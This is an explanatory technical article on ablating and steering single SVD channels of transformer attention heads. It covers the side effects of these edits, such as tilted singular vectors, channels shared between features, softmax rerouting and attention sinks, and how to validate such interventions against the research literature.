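# Side effects of ablating and steering attention channels, and how to validate such interventions

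## Attention channels and the ways of intervening on them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its attention heads carry information from one token's position in the text to another's. An attention channel is one of several dozen simple pieces into which linear algebra splits a head's weights. Each channel matches one kind of token with another or carries one kind of information between positions.

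Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs, delete or amplify channels to test an explanation or to change what the model does. To test whether a channel makes the model link "pumpkin" to "Halloween", for example, they can delete the channel and check whether the link breaks. Whatever the purpose, other behaviour often changes too, because a channel shares its head with many other channels, and the head shares the rest of the network with every other computation the model runs.

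### Inside an attention head

The model keeps a running vector for each token. It starts as a learned vector for the token (in some models with a second vector added for its position). In each layer, the attention heads add to it first, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units that processes each token separately, adds to it too. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and stress that it is the sum of everything added so far and does no processing of its own. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, the stream holds 768 numbers per token, and each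 of the twelve layers has twelve heads.

One head works as follows. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value, all much shorter than the original (64 numbers in GPT-2 small). To update token $t$, it takes the dot product of $t$'s query with the key of every token $s$ up to and including $t$ itself. These are the attention scores. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the stream at $t$. If $h_t$ is the stream vector at token $t$ after the layer's normalisation step, and $d'$ is the length of a query, then

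$$
\text{score}_{ts}=\frac{h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_s}{\sqrt{d'}},\qquad
A_{ts}=\frac{e^{\text{score}_{ts}}}{\sum_{r\le t}e^{\text{score}_{tr}}},\qquad
\text{out}_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{ts}\,W_O W_V h_s .
$$

The four matrices appear only as two products. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the head's QK circuit, determines how much each token attends to each other token. The product $W_O W_V$, its OV circuit, determines what the head copies from an attended token and writes to its output. Elhage and colleagues observe that which tokens a head moves information from is therefore separable from what information it moves, and the rest of the discussion depends on this separation.

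### What one channel does

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each made of two unit vectors and a non-negative strength. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, apply it to both products:

$$
W_Q^\top W_K=\sum_{i=1}^{d'}\lambda_i\,q_i k_i^\top,\qquad
W_O W_V=\sum_{j=1}^{d'}\omega_j\,o_j v_j^\top .
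$$

In GPT-2 small, each product is a 768-by-768 matrix but has only 64 terms, because the head maps its inputs to vectors with 64 entries. Within each family ($q$, $k$, $o$ or $v$), the vectors are at right angles to one another.

A QK channel is one term $\lambda_i q_i k_i^\top$. Its contribution to the score, before the division by $\sqrt{d'}$, is $\lambda_i\,(q_i^\top h_t)(k_i^\top h_s)$. This is large only if the token being updated has a large component along $q_i$ and the source token has a large component along $k_i$, which is why Cho and colleagues compare the pair to a key and a lock. In their example, the second QK channel of Head 25 in Layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B pairs festival words on the query side with months and holidays on the key side (an automated labelling tool produced these descriptions), so a later "pumpkin" attends strongly to an earlier "Halloween". Two negative components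 multiply to a positive number, so each channel also raises the score for a second, opposite pair of token types. Cho and colleagues therefore label the two directions of every singular vector separately.

An OV channel is one term $\omega_j o_j v_j^\top$. It measures how much of the direction $v_j$ an attended token contains and writes a vector of length $\omega_j|v_j^\top h_s|$ along $o_j$, which the head then scales by the attention weight. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, describes the same triple as an input direction, an output direction and a gain. (It multiplies its matrices in the opposite order, so there the left singular vector is the one the head reads from. Papers differ on this and it is easy to get backwards.)

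OV channels add up in the head's output, so removing one while holding the attention weights fixed removes exactly that term. QK channels add up only in the attention scores, which then pass through a single softmax. No weight ties a particular QK channel to a particular OV channel, so if the pumpkin channel raises the attention on "Halloween", every OV channel in the head writes more of whatever it reads from that token.

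Each head has 64 channels of each kind, but a single channel can matter because an attention score often depends on only a few of them. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, studied the scores GPT-2 small computes on unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the correct next word is the recipient's name. For each pair of tokens, they treated as noise the largest set of channels whose contributions to the score summed to zero or less. This typically left 20 channels or fewer, and often two or three. The remaining channels varied with the input, so a channel that hardly matters for one sentence may contribute much of the score in another. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer a partial explanation for this sparsity. In a small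 artificial model, they found that training moves a head's singular vectors towards the features the head has to match.

The formulas need some care on real models. GPT-2 adds constant bias terms to its queries and keys. Franco and Crovella handle these by appending a 1 to every token vector and folding the biases into a slightly larger matrix, and *Beyond Components* (2025) does the same for OV matrices and MLPs. Position is harder to handle. Llama and many other recent models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the tokens' positions. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) shows that the score between two tokens then contains an extra rotation matrix, $W_Q^\top R(t-s)\,W_K$. The plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ therefore gives the exact score only when a token attends to itself, and at every other distance the true matrix has different singular vectors. *Talking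 Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), which decomposes the heads of GPT-2 small, lists this as a limitation of its method. Cho and colleagues leave the rotation out of their formula but show their main results on Llama, so their QK channels there are best treated as approximations. The rotation does not affect OV channels.

### Other things that go by the name "channel"

The word "channel" has several meanings in this literature, and a result about one kind of channel need not hold for another. Elhage and colleagues call the entire residual stream a communication channel. Merullo and colleagues use "communication channel" for a link between two heads, in which an earlier head writes into a small subspace that a later head reads. Wang counts three channels between any two heads, one each for the later head's queries, keys and values, so each channel is a whole pathway into the later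 head. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, uses the word for a single coordinate of a head, together with the column of weights it multiplies. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) decomposes the table of scores a head produces on one text, so its channels are patterns over positions in that text and change with the text.

An attention channel here means one rank-one term of a head's QK or OV circuit, computed from the weights. Franco and Crovella call this an orthogonal slice, and Merullo and colleagues call it a component matrix.

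### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Something has to stand in the gap, and the methods differ in what they put there.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero. This is the simplest choice, but zero is arbitrary, and the network may never have produced it in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises this objection to its own main method, then repeats the experiments with averages. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes a separate average for each token position and adds a variant, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) prefers it because every replacement is then a value the network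 really produces. The same paper warns that mean and resample ablation are not interchangeable, because mean ablation runs the model on an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different activations, and the results can differ in a nonlinear network.

Mean and resample ablation also remove less than they seem to, because they delete only the information that varies across the reference texts (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). If every reference text is in English, for example, a component that marks the text as English will still do so after ablation.

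The usual way to edit a single channel is to set one singular value to zero. Merullo and colleagues did this to the weights of GPT-2 small, in heads that steer a later head away from copying the wrong name. They decomposed the OV matrix as $USV^\top$, set one entry of $S$ to zero to get $S'$, and used $U\sqrt{S'}$ and $\sqrt{S'}V^\top$ as the new output and value matrices. For an OV channel, this zero-ablates the amount written along $o_j$. If the channel writes roughly the same amount on all text, the edit also removes that constant, and later layers receive a vector unlike those they received in training. Mean ablation would leave the constant in place.

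Replacing a QK channel's term with the same constant for every source token has exactly the same effect as zeroing it, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax. But replacing only the query side, $q_i^\top h_t$, with its average makes the head attend more to source tokens with a large component along $k_i$, regardless of the query token. Both interventions could be reported as a "mean ablation" of the same QK channel, even though their effects are quite different.

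Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on another input. The two inputs usually differ in one respect, so a change in the output suggests that this difference caused it. Cho and colleagues used patching to measure how much one word changes the representation of another. They placed two words in sequence, such as "Newton, he", and saved the vector at "he". They then substituted that vector for the usual one at "he" in unrelated questions and measured how much the answers changed. With the patch at Layer 5 of Llama 3.2-1B, nouns for people changed "who" more than they changed "which". This patch replaces the whole stream vector at one token. A narrower patch changes only one direction. For a unit vector $v$, it replaces $h$ with $h+(v^\top h'-v^\top h)\,v$, where $h'$ comes from the other run, and leaves the part of $h$ orthogonal to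 $v$ unchanged.

Steering pushes an activation in a chosen direction instead of restoring or removing anything. The commonest recipe takes the average activation on texts that show some trait, subtracts the average on texts that lack it, multiplies the difference by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it at every token while the model runs. Too large an $\alpha$ degrades the text. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, compare the places where one can add such a vector:

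- Added to a head's queries, it shifts attention towards tokens whose keys point the same way as the vector.
- Added to the values, it passes straight into the head's output as a fixed addition, whatever the head attends to, because the attention weights sum to one.
- Added equally to all keys, it does nothing at all, since every score for a given query moves by the same amount. (In a model with rotary positions this requires adding it after the rotation.)
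- Added to the input of an attention layer, it changes the queries and values of all the layer's heads together, in proportions that the experimenter cannot adjust.
- Added to the residual stream, which along with head outputs is the usual choice, it reaches the MLPs and all later layers as well.

The vectors Torop and colleagues use range over a head's full query or value space and are not confined to one channel. Steering queries and values beat the alternatives in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but this result is not evidence about single channels. To steer one channel, an experimenter can multiply its singular value by some factor or add a multiple of $o_j$ to the head's output. Merullo and colleagues also tried replacing a head's entire output with a scaled copy of one channel's output direction. This is a much bigger intervention because it removes the contributions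 of the head's 63 other OV channels and bypasses its attention.

### The place of the edit

Two edits can name the same direction and differ enormously in reach. Because the vectors $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are at right angles, deleting a QK channel satisfies

$$
W_Q^\top W_K-\lambda_i q_i k_i^\top=(I-q_i q_i^\top)\,W_Q^\top W_K .
$$

The right-hand side shows that deleting the channel is the same as removing the component along $q_i$ from the vector that this head turns into queries. The stream still contains that component, and every other head and MLP still reads it. Removing $k_i$ from what the head turns into keys gives the same result, but only in models without rotary positions. Similarly, deleting OV channel $j$ is the same as removing $v_j$ from what one head reads as values, or $o_j$ from what that head writes, though other heads may still write along $o_j$.

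An alternative is to project the direction out of the residual stream, replacing each stream vector $x$ with $x-vv^\top x$ for a unit vector $v$. Any later component that reads the stream through a weight vector $w$ then receives $w^\top x-(w^\top v)(v^\top x)$ instead of $w^\top x$. Its input changes unless $w$ is orthogonal to $v$ or $x$ had no component along $v$. In GPT-2 small, 144 heads and 36,864 MLP units read from the same 768 dimensions, so few directions can be read by only one of them.

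Wang measured how much damage this can do when the target is induction, a model's ability to continue a repeated passage by copying what followed the first time. Wang chose two directions from the weights and projected them out at the input of every layer and again before the final prediction. In GPT-2 small this removed 92.3 per cent of the benefit the model gets from repetition, against 0.2 per cent for a random pair of directions. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which makes the correct next token about five times less likely on (geometric) average. In Pythia-6.9B the same procedure removed 89.5 per cent of induction and raised the ordinary loss by 8.6 nats, a factor of more than five thousand. The directions clearly matter for copying, and the random control shows that losing two dimensions is harmless in itself. But a model in that state can barely predict text at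 all, so it would be odd to describe the result as the removal of induction.

A weight edit to one head is narrower, though not always as narrow as intended. In Llama 3.1, groups of four heads share one set of values, so changing the value matrix to edit one head also changes the other three. Applying the projection to the head's own output matrix, as $(I-o_j o_j^\top)W_O$, avoids this. Weight edits also act on every token of every input, whereas a patch or a steering vector can be limited to chosen tokens. Even the most local edit has effects beyond the components it changes directly, because later layers read what the edited head writes.

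To validate an intervention on a channel, researchers need to check whether the target changed, what else changed, and whether the target changed for the stated reason. Cho and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero in their Halloween head, and the attention from "pumpkin" fell as they had predicted. Since the edit necessarily removed that channel's term from the score, the fall confirms that the channel supplied a good part of the score on that sentence, but not that the model's later text about pumpkins would differ. Oskin argues that side effects have to be measured together with the target, because almost any edit will work if it is strong enough and do no harm if it is weak enough. Even if the model does stop linking pumpkins to Halloween, it may have lost that match, or the edit may have disturbed the head or the layers after it in a way that would also spoil many other links.

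## When a channel carries more than its label says

A label such as "festival words attend to months and holidays" implies that a channel picks out one kind of word on each side and nothing else. Singular value decomposition does not guarantee this, since it would also split a matrix of random numbers into channels. If a trained head's channels match meaningful properties of text, that must be a result of training.

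### Why a channel might match one feature

Franco and colleagues set out to explain when this happens. They call a property, such as "this word names a festival", a feature if the model represents it by a consistent direction and uses it. They assume that a token's vector is the sum of the directions of the features present in it, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Nobody knows the true feature directions of a real language model, so they trained a toy model whose directions they could look up.

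The toy model has 20 features in 10 dimensions and learns two tasks at once. It has to recover the strength of every feature from a token's vector, and its single attention head has to attend from tokens containing feature 0 to tokens containing feature 1. After training, the head's QK matrix $\Omega$ had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along features 0 and 1. If $w_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, the score $w_0^\top\Omega w_1$ has to be high, which pulls $\Omega w_1$ towards $w_0$. The scores of $w_1$ with all other features have to be low, which keeps $\Omega w_1$ from pointing towards any of them.

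Features 0 and 1 also became orthogonal to the other 18, because overlapping features are harder to recover separately. Without this effect, several channels could not each match a feature, because a head's singular vectors are always orthogonal to each other and features generally are not. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to match, all 20 pairs lined up with channels.

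For a single pair there is a theorem. Let the columns of $X$ be the features that can occur in the query token and the columns of $Y$ those that can occur in the other tokens, and let $\Sigma_X=XX^\top$ and $\Sigma_Y=YY^\top$. Suppose that every feature occurs independently with the same probability, that the head chooses between at least two tokens, that both matrices are invertible, and that only the pair $(x_1,y_1)$ should attract attention. Then the training loss has exactly one minimum:

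$$
\Omega^\star=\alpha\,(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1)(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1)^\top .
$$

The head has a single channel, with singular vectors proportional to $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$. If the features spread evenly over all directions, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the channel points exactly along $x_1$; otherwise, it tilts away from $x_1$.

Part of this result comes from the set-up. A "teacher" head produces the attention pattern that the model learns to imitate, and Franco and colleagues define the teacher as this same matrix, which is the least-squares solution to the requirement that the pair score 1 and every other pair score 0. The theorem adds that training recovers the teacher and that no other matrix does equally well. It covers only QK channels, and no comparable result covers the directions that OV channels read and write.

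### Reading a feature and writing it

The tilt has a practical consequence, and two features in two dimensions are enough to show it. Take $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0.6,0.8)$, which overlap with a cosine of 0.6. Then

$$
\Sigma_X=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.75\end{pmatrix},
$$

and rescaling to unit length gives the singular vector $u=(0.8,-0.6)$. Its dot product with $x_1$ is 0.8 and its dot product with $x_2$ is exactly zero, so as a detector of $x_1$ it could hardly be better. The feature direction $x_1$ would do worse, because it gives a reading of 0.6 on a token that contains only $x_2$.

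For steering, the comparison is reversed. Since $u=1.25\,x_1-0.75\,x_2$, adding $u$ to an activation adds 1.25 units of $x_1$ and removes 0.75 units of $x_2$. The second change is a side effect that inspecting the channel's activity would not reveal, because that activity doesn't depend on $x_2$. The table shows the results of several edits to an activation that starts with $a$ units of $x_1$ and $b$ units of $x_2$.

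| Edit | Units of $x_1$ afterwards | Units of $x_2$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add $u$ | $a+1.25$ | $b-0.75$ |
| Add $x_1$ | $a+1$ | $b$ |
| Project out $u$ | $0$ | $b+0.6a$ |
| Project out $x_1$ | $-0.6b$ | $b$ |
| Read with $u$, divide the reading by 0.8, then subtract that many units of $x_1$ | $0$ | $b$ |

Neither projection is clean. Projecting out $u$ removes $x_1$ but leaves 0.6 units of $x_2$ for every unit removed, so a later component with a good detector for $x_2$ will respond to it even though it was never in the text. A clean removal needs to use $u$ to measure how much $x_1$ is present and then subtract that amount along $x_1$.

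Deleting the channel inside its own head avoids this problem. The head's other channels read directions orthogonal to $u$, so their readings stay the same. The problem arises when an experimenter adds a channel's query or key vector to the residual stream, or projects it out of the stream, because every later component can read the result.

How far real channels tilt is uncertain. Franco and colleagues write $\Sigma_X$ as $\frac{N}{D}(I+E_X)$, for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, and use the largest singular value of $E_X$ to measure how uneven $\Sigma_X$ is. This value is 0.6 in the two-feature example, but they found values between 10 and 55 in GPT-2 small, depending on the layer. The bound they prove on the tilt is informative only when the values on both sides are below about 0.11, so it does not usefully limit the tilt in GPT-2. In the toy model, they fixed the features, stretched them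 along one random direction until the unevenness reached the levels in GPT-2, and trained only the head. The average cosine between a feature and its nearest singular vector stayed above 0.75.

They describe this as good alignment, and it is good enough for recognising which feature a channel responds to. But a channel can meet that standard and still make a steering vector with a large unwanted component, as in the example, where the cosine between $u$ and $x_1$ is 0.8.

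Multiplying a singular vector by $\Sigma_X$ undoes the tilt. In the example it turns $(0.8,-0.6)$ into $(0.8,0)$, and in the stretched toy model it brought the vectors much closer to the features. Under the theorem's assumptions, the covariance of the activations is proportional to $\Sigma_X$, so one could in principle make the correction without knowing the features. In a real model, some features are far more common than others and many occur together, so the correction is only a sensible guess.

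### Evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia

Since the features of a real model are unknown, Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If channels match features and a pair of tokens shares only a few relevant features, a few channels should supply most of the attention. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so they subtracted the average score on the other tokens from the score on the attended token and broke the result down by channel.

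In Pythia-160M, a small model with public training checkpoints, the researchers studied 12 heads that earlier work had linked to sentences like the one they used, in which Simon decides to give a basketball to Andrew. At the start of training, the contributions were spread over many channels. By the end, one to four channels typically accounted for the whole difference, though some heads remained less concentrated. In GPT-2 small, most heads again needed only a few channels across 128 such sentences. The concentration disappeared when the researchers rotated Pythia's singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, so it does not come merely from a few large singular values. In several Pythia heads, the biggest contributions came from channels with some of the smallest singular values.

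This is good evidence that training shapes the directions a head reads along, but weaker evidence that those directions are the features. In the two-feature example, the decomposition is as concentrated as it can be, since the channel supplies the whole score when $x_1$ is present and nothing when only $x_2$ is. Yet $u$ still differs from $x_1$ by 37 degrees.

### Several jobs in one head, several features in one channel

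A head usually does more than one thing. *Beyond Components* examined head 6 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small, which earlier work had named a "name mover" because it copies the recipient's name to the end of a sentence like the one about Simon and Andrew. The head's first singular direction responded strongly to the first token of the text, whatever it was. The seventh separated names from verbs, with average readings of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". The twenty-eighth also responded to names, and in one example it responded more strongly to the first mention of "Kevin" (5.22) than to the second (2.07).

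Deleting the seventh direction as "the name direction" would also remove the head's response to verbs and leave the twenty-eighth direction, which still responds to names. The first direction probably has little to do with names, since *Beyond Components* found similar first-token directions in other heads and layers.

*Beyond Components* trained a mask to find out which directions a task needs. The mask assigned each direction a number between 0 and 1, and was trained to switch off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. On the sentences with two names, it switched off 91 per cent of the directions, and accuracy fell from 79 to 70 per cent. On a task about which year could follow another, it switched off 95 per cent, but the exact-match rate was only 33 per cent, which seems inconsistent with the paper's remark that the pruning had minimal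 impact. The mask also reflects only the texts used to train it. A direction that isn't needed for sentences about Simon and Andrew may be needed for others, so the mask cannot predict what else a deletion would change. *Beyond Components* notes that it has no formal justification for treating each direction as a separate causal routine, that a computation may be spread over many weak directions, and that the causal role of each direction remains to be established.

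Conversely, several features can share one channel when a head has more pairs to match than channels. Franco and colleagues gave a toy head five channels and up to ten pairs. The strongest pairs each kept their own channel, and the weakest all shared the channel with the smallest singular value. A shared channel also creates unintended matches, because its score is the product of one query reading and one key reading. If it links "pumpkin" to "Halloween" and "invoice" to "Tuesday", it also raises attention from "pumpkin" to "Tuesday" and from "invoice" to "Halloween". Deleting the channel would break all four links. In Pythia, channels with small singular values often contributed most. Whether they are also shared is an open question, and it matters for anyone who wants to delete them.

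### The festival head

The head with the Halloween channel, head 25 in layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, does several jobs. Cho and colleagues ran an automatic labelling tool on the top three singular vectors of every head in the model. The tool gave this head's second QK channel festival and holiday labels, and it gave the first QK channel a query-side label about phrases like "from [place]". Cho and colleagues interpret the first channel as one for locating places and point out that a researcher who stopped at the name "Halloween head" would have missed it.

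The place-name channel does not quite fit its name either. Its key-side label includes abbreviations such as NY and TX, but also "Inc" and file extensions. The channel may match short capitalised strings that tend to follow names, or it may combine several unrelated matches, and the label alone is not enough to tell which.

Cho and colleagues set the festival channel's $\lambda_2$ to zero and showed the damage to the attention from "pumpkin" in maps of attention scores for example sentences. They report no effect on the model's output, whether on the predicted next word, the loss on ordinary text, or an answer to a question about pumpkins. They suggest that the head copies Halloween-related meaning to "pumpkin", so the word comes to mean a Halloween pumpkin instead of a vegetable. The labels of the head's first two OV channels, which mention Christmas, pumpkin spice and Halloween, fit that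 explanation. The ablation did not test this explanation, because it changed only where the head attends.

Cho and colleagues also caution that a singular vector need not stand for a single concept, and one concept may be spread over several vectors, so a one-sentence label for each vector may be the wrong format. They add that the labelling tool can produce spurious explanations that generalise poorly. Many of their vectors scored zero. They suggest this may be because the tool looks for literal content in the text and misses vectors with a more abstract or grammatical role.

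### What a good label is worth

The festival channel's labels scored 0.96 and 1.00 out of a possible 1, but these scores are weaker evidence than they look. The tool collects the 16 texts that activate a direction most and asks a language model to describe what they share. It then tests how well the description separates 8 other texts that activate the direction from 20 random texts that do not. Most random texts have nothing to do with festivals, so a rough description can score well. With only 8 positive examples, the test can also easily miss a second meaning. If a tenth of the texts that activate a channel were unrelated to its label, a random sample of 8 of those texts would include none of the unrelated ones 43 per cent of the time.

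A more basic problem, which Cho and colleagues acknowledge, is that directions we have no reason to consider meaningful can get good labels too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They trained them on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, and most clearly in the largest model, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained model.

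A likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so some directions single out a particular word, and a label like "the word 'he'" scores well. In one control, Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving every token a new random vector at each occurrence, and the scores fell to near chance. They also found a difference that the scores had missed, which was that a typical direction in the random copies responded to one word or a handful, while directions in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range. They note that sparse autoencoders may still find real features in trained models.

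*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and kept the language model intact. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This autoencoder's labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one and 0.5 for guessing. On a test of editing one fact about a city without changing the others, the constrained autoencoder scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

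These directions are less random than they sound, because a cosine of 0.8 lets each one turn by 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of freedom to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With the dictionary completely frozen, the editing score fell to about 0.6. In the version most like an attention channel, Korznikov and colleagues froze the vectors that read from the activations, as a channel's query, key and value vectors also do. About 30 per cent of the directions in that version got labels that scored above 0.7. Good labels are therefore much more common among random reading directions than one might expect, but a fully trained autoencoder still produces far more of them.

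None of these experiments used singular vectors, and their scoring methods differ, so the numbers do not carry over directly to the festival channel. They do show that a channel's label should be compared with the labels that the same tool gives to random directions in the same layer, which has not been done here. The channel's label should beat those labels as well as random guessing, which scores 0.143 in Cho and colleagues' paper. The festival label links different words, including "pumpkin" and "Halloween", whereas the directions in Heap and colleagues' random networks mostly responded to single words. This counts in the label's favour, but it is not decisive, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen autoencoders also produced broad labels, including one for words about kindness and good character.

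Even a perfect label would describe only the texts on which a direction gives a high reading. In the two-feature example, the detector $u$ would have a perfect label for $x_1$, but adding $u$ to the residual stream would still remove $x_2$.

### Ties, signs and distance

A channel can also depend on arbitrary choices in the algebra. If two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique. For $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=\lambda$ and any angle $\theta$,

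$$
\lambda\,(q_1k_1^\top+q_2k_2^\top)=\lambda\,(q_1'k_1'^\top+q_2'k_2'^\top),
$$

where $q_1'=\cos\theta\,q_1+\sin\theta\,q_2$ and $q_2'=-\sin\theta\,q_1+\cos\theta\,q_2$, and likewise for the $k$ vectors. The head computes the same scores whichever pair one uses. A festival channel and a place-name channel of equal strength could equally well come out as two channels that each match a blend of festivals and places, and deleting either would then weaken both kinds of match.

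Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause a similar problem because a tiny change in the weights can turn the vectors a long way. This may affect the festival head, where Cho and colleagues list singular values of 5.05 for the festival channel and 4.87 for the place-name channel. Lowering one by 0.09 and raising the other by 0.09, less than 2 per cent of either, would make them equal and leave the two channels undefined. The different labels suggest that the decomposition did separate two kinds of match, though this again relies on automatic labels. The toy experiments with several pairs don't help here, since Franco and colleagues always gave the pairs different target strengths. One safe option in a near-tie is to delete the whole group of tied channels, because the space they span together does not depend on how the algorithm divided it.

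The signs of singular vectors are also arbitrary. Flipping both vectors of a channel leaves the term $\lambda_i q_i k_i^\top$ unchanged, so software may return either version. The sign doesn't affect an ablation, which removes the match between the two positive ends, the match between the two negative ends, and the penalty on mixed pairs. In steering, however, the sign determines whether adding the vector strengthens or weakens the labelled property. In the festival head, for example, the labels about Christmas and Halloween belong to the negative ends of the first two value vectors, so adding those vectors as the software returned them would push away from the holidays.

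The last complication is that Llama rotates queries and keys according to their position, so the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is only approximate for tokens at different positions. The size of the error depends on which coordinates a channel uses, because the rotation groups coordinates into pairs and turns each pair at its own speed. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so two vectors in that pair that match at distance zero point in opposite directions about three tokens apart, and the channel then lowers a score that it was supposed to raise. The slowest pairs hardly turn over a short text.

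Franco and colleagues added rotary encoding to their toy model and trained it on texts of 16 tokens. Features whose match did not depend on distance ended up in the slowly rotating coordinates, while a pair whose match was meant to vary with distance ended up in coordinates that rotated at the right speed. As a result, the singular vectors of the plain product still lined up with the features. That is reassuring for a channel like the festival one, whose match should hold at any distance, but 16 tokens is very short, and a slow rotation can still add up over thousands of tokens. The fall in attention from "pumpkin" shows that the channel worked at the distances in Cho and colleagues' example sentences. Repeating the ablation with more and more text between "Halloween" and "pumpkin" would test whether the same channel is used at longer distances.

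## How changing one attention score moves attention on every token

When Cho and colleagues deleted the festival channel, attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" fell. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so the lost attention went to other tokens. The head therefore copied more from some tokens whose match with "pumpkin" may not have changed. Researchers call this attention rerouting. Any edit to a QK channel can cause it, and the softmax function determines how large it is.

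### The softmax response

Take a single token that a head is updating. Let $s_j$ be its score with token $j$, after the division by $\sqrt{d'}$, and let $\alpha_j$ be the resulting attention weight. Then $\log\alpha_j=s_j-\log\sum_r e^{s_r}$, and differentiating gives

$$
d\alpha_j=\alpha_j\Big(ds_j-\sum_r\alpha_r\,ds_r\Big).
$$

A token gains attention only if its score rises by more than the average change in score, weighted by the attention each token already has. If every score rises by the same amount, no weights change. If only the first score changes, the first weight changes by $\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)\,ds_1$ and every other weight by $-\alpha_j\alpha_1\,ds_1$. The other tokens divide the gain or loss in proportion to the attention they already had. Their weights barely change if the edited token has a tiny weight, but all of them shift noticeably if it is dominant.

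Deleting a channel is often a large change, which needs the exact formula. If token $j$'s score changes by $\delta_j$, its new weight is

$$
\alpha_j'=\frac{\alpha_j e^{\delta_j}}{\sum_r \alpha_r e^{\delta_r}},\qquad\text{with}\quad
\delta_j=-\frac{\lambda_i\,(q_i^\top h_t)(k_i^\top h_j)}{\sqrt{d'}}
$$

for the deletion of QK channel $i$.

Suppose four tokens have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and one channel contributes 3 to the first score and 0 to the others.

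| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after deletion | Weight after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.644 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.237 | 2 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.087 | 1 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.083 |

Tokens 2, 3 and 4 keep their scores, yet the head now writes about 2.6 times as much from each of them. (The small-change formula would predict a weight of −0.04 for the first token, which is impossible.)

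If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output before the deletion was $0.237v_2+0.087v_3+0.032v_4$, passed through the output matrix. Deleting the channel makes this output 2.6 times as long without changing its direction, so an experimenter who meant to remove something has amplified everything the head copies. A map of the attention from one word to another would show only the intended decrease.

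In general, lowering one token's score by $\Delta$ multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-\alpha_1(1-e^{-\Delta}))$, which is never more than $e^\Delta$. The factor grows with the edited token's share of the attention. If the first token had started with a weight of 0.99, the same 3-point cut would have multiplied the other weights by 17. A head like that looks idle in an attention map, so a researcher could easily assume that editing it would have little effect.

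### Tokens that absorb idle attention

Heads with one dominant token are common. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens. In language models, it is often the first token of the text, even when that token has little to do with the meaning. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that sinks serve two functions that look the same in an attention map.

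Some sinks act as an off switch. The softmax cannot give every token a weight of zero, so a head with nothing to add still has to attend to something. It can stay quiet by attending to a token whose value vector is almost zero. Fesser and colleagues show that a strongly concentrated head has no other way to do it: if the sink takes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then

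$$
\|v_{\text{sink}}\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.
$$

They also trained a single head to output zero for tokens with a positive component along one fixed direction and to reproduce all other tokens. The trained head sent the flagged tokens to a sink with a value near zero, and one singular value of its QK matrix became much larger than the rest. In other words, the head had built its off switch out of one strong QK channel. Deleting that channel would switch the head on for exactly the tokens on which it should be silent. (A large singular value does not prove that a channel has this job, as they point out.)

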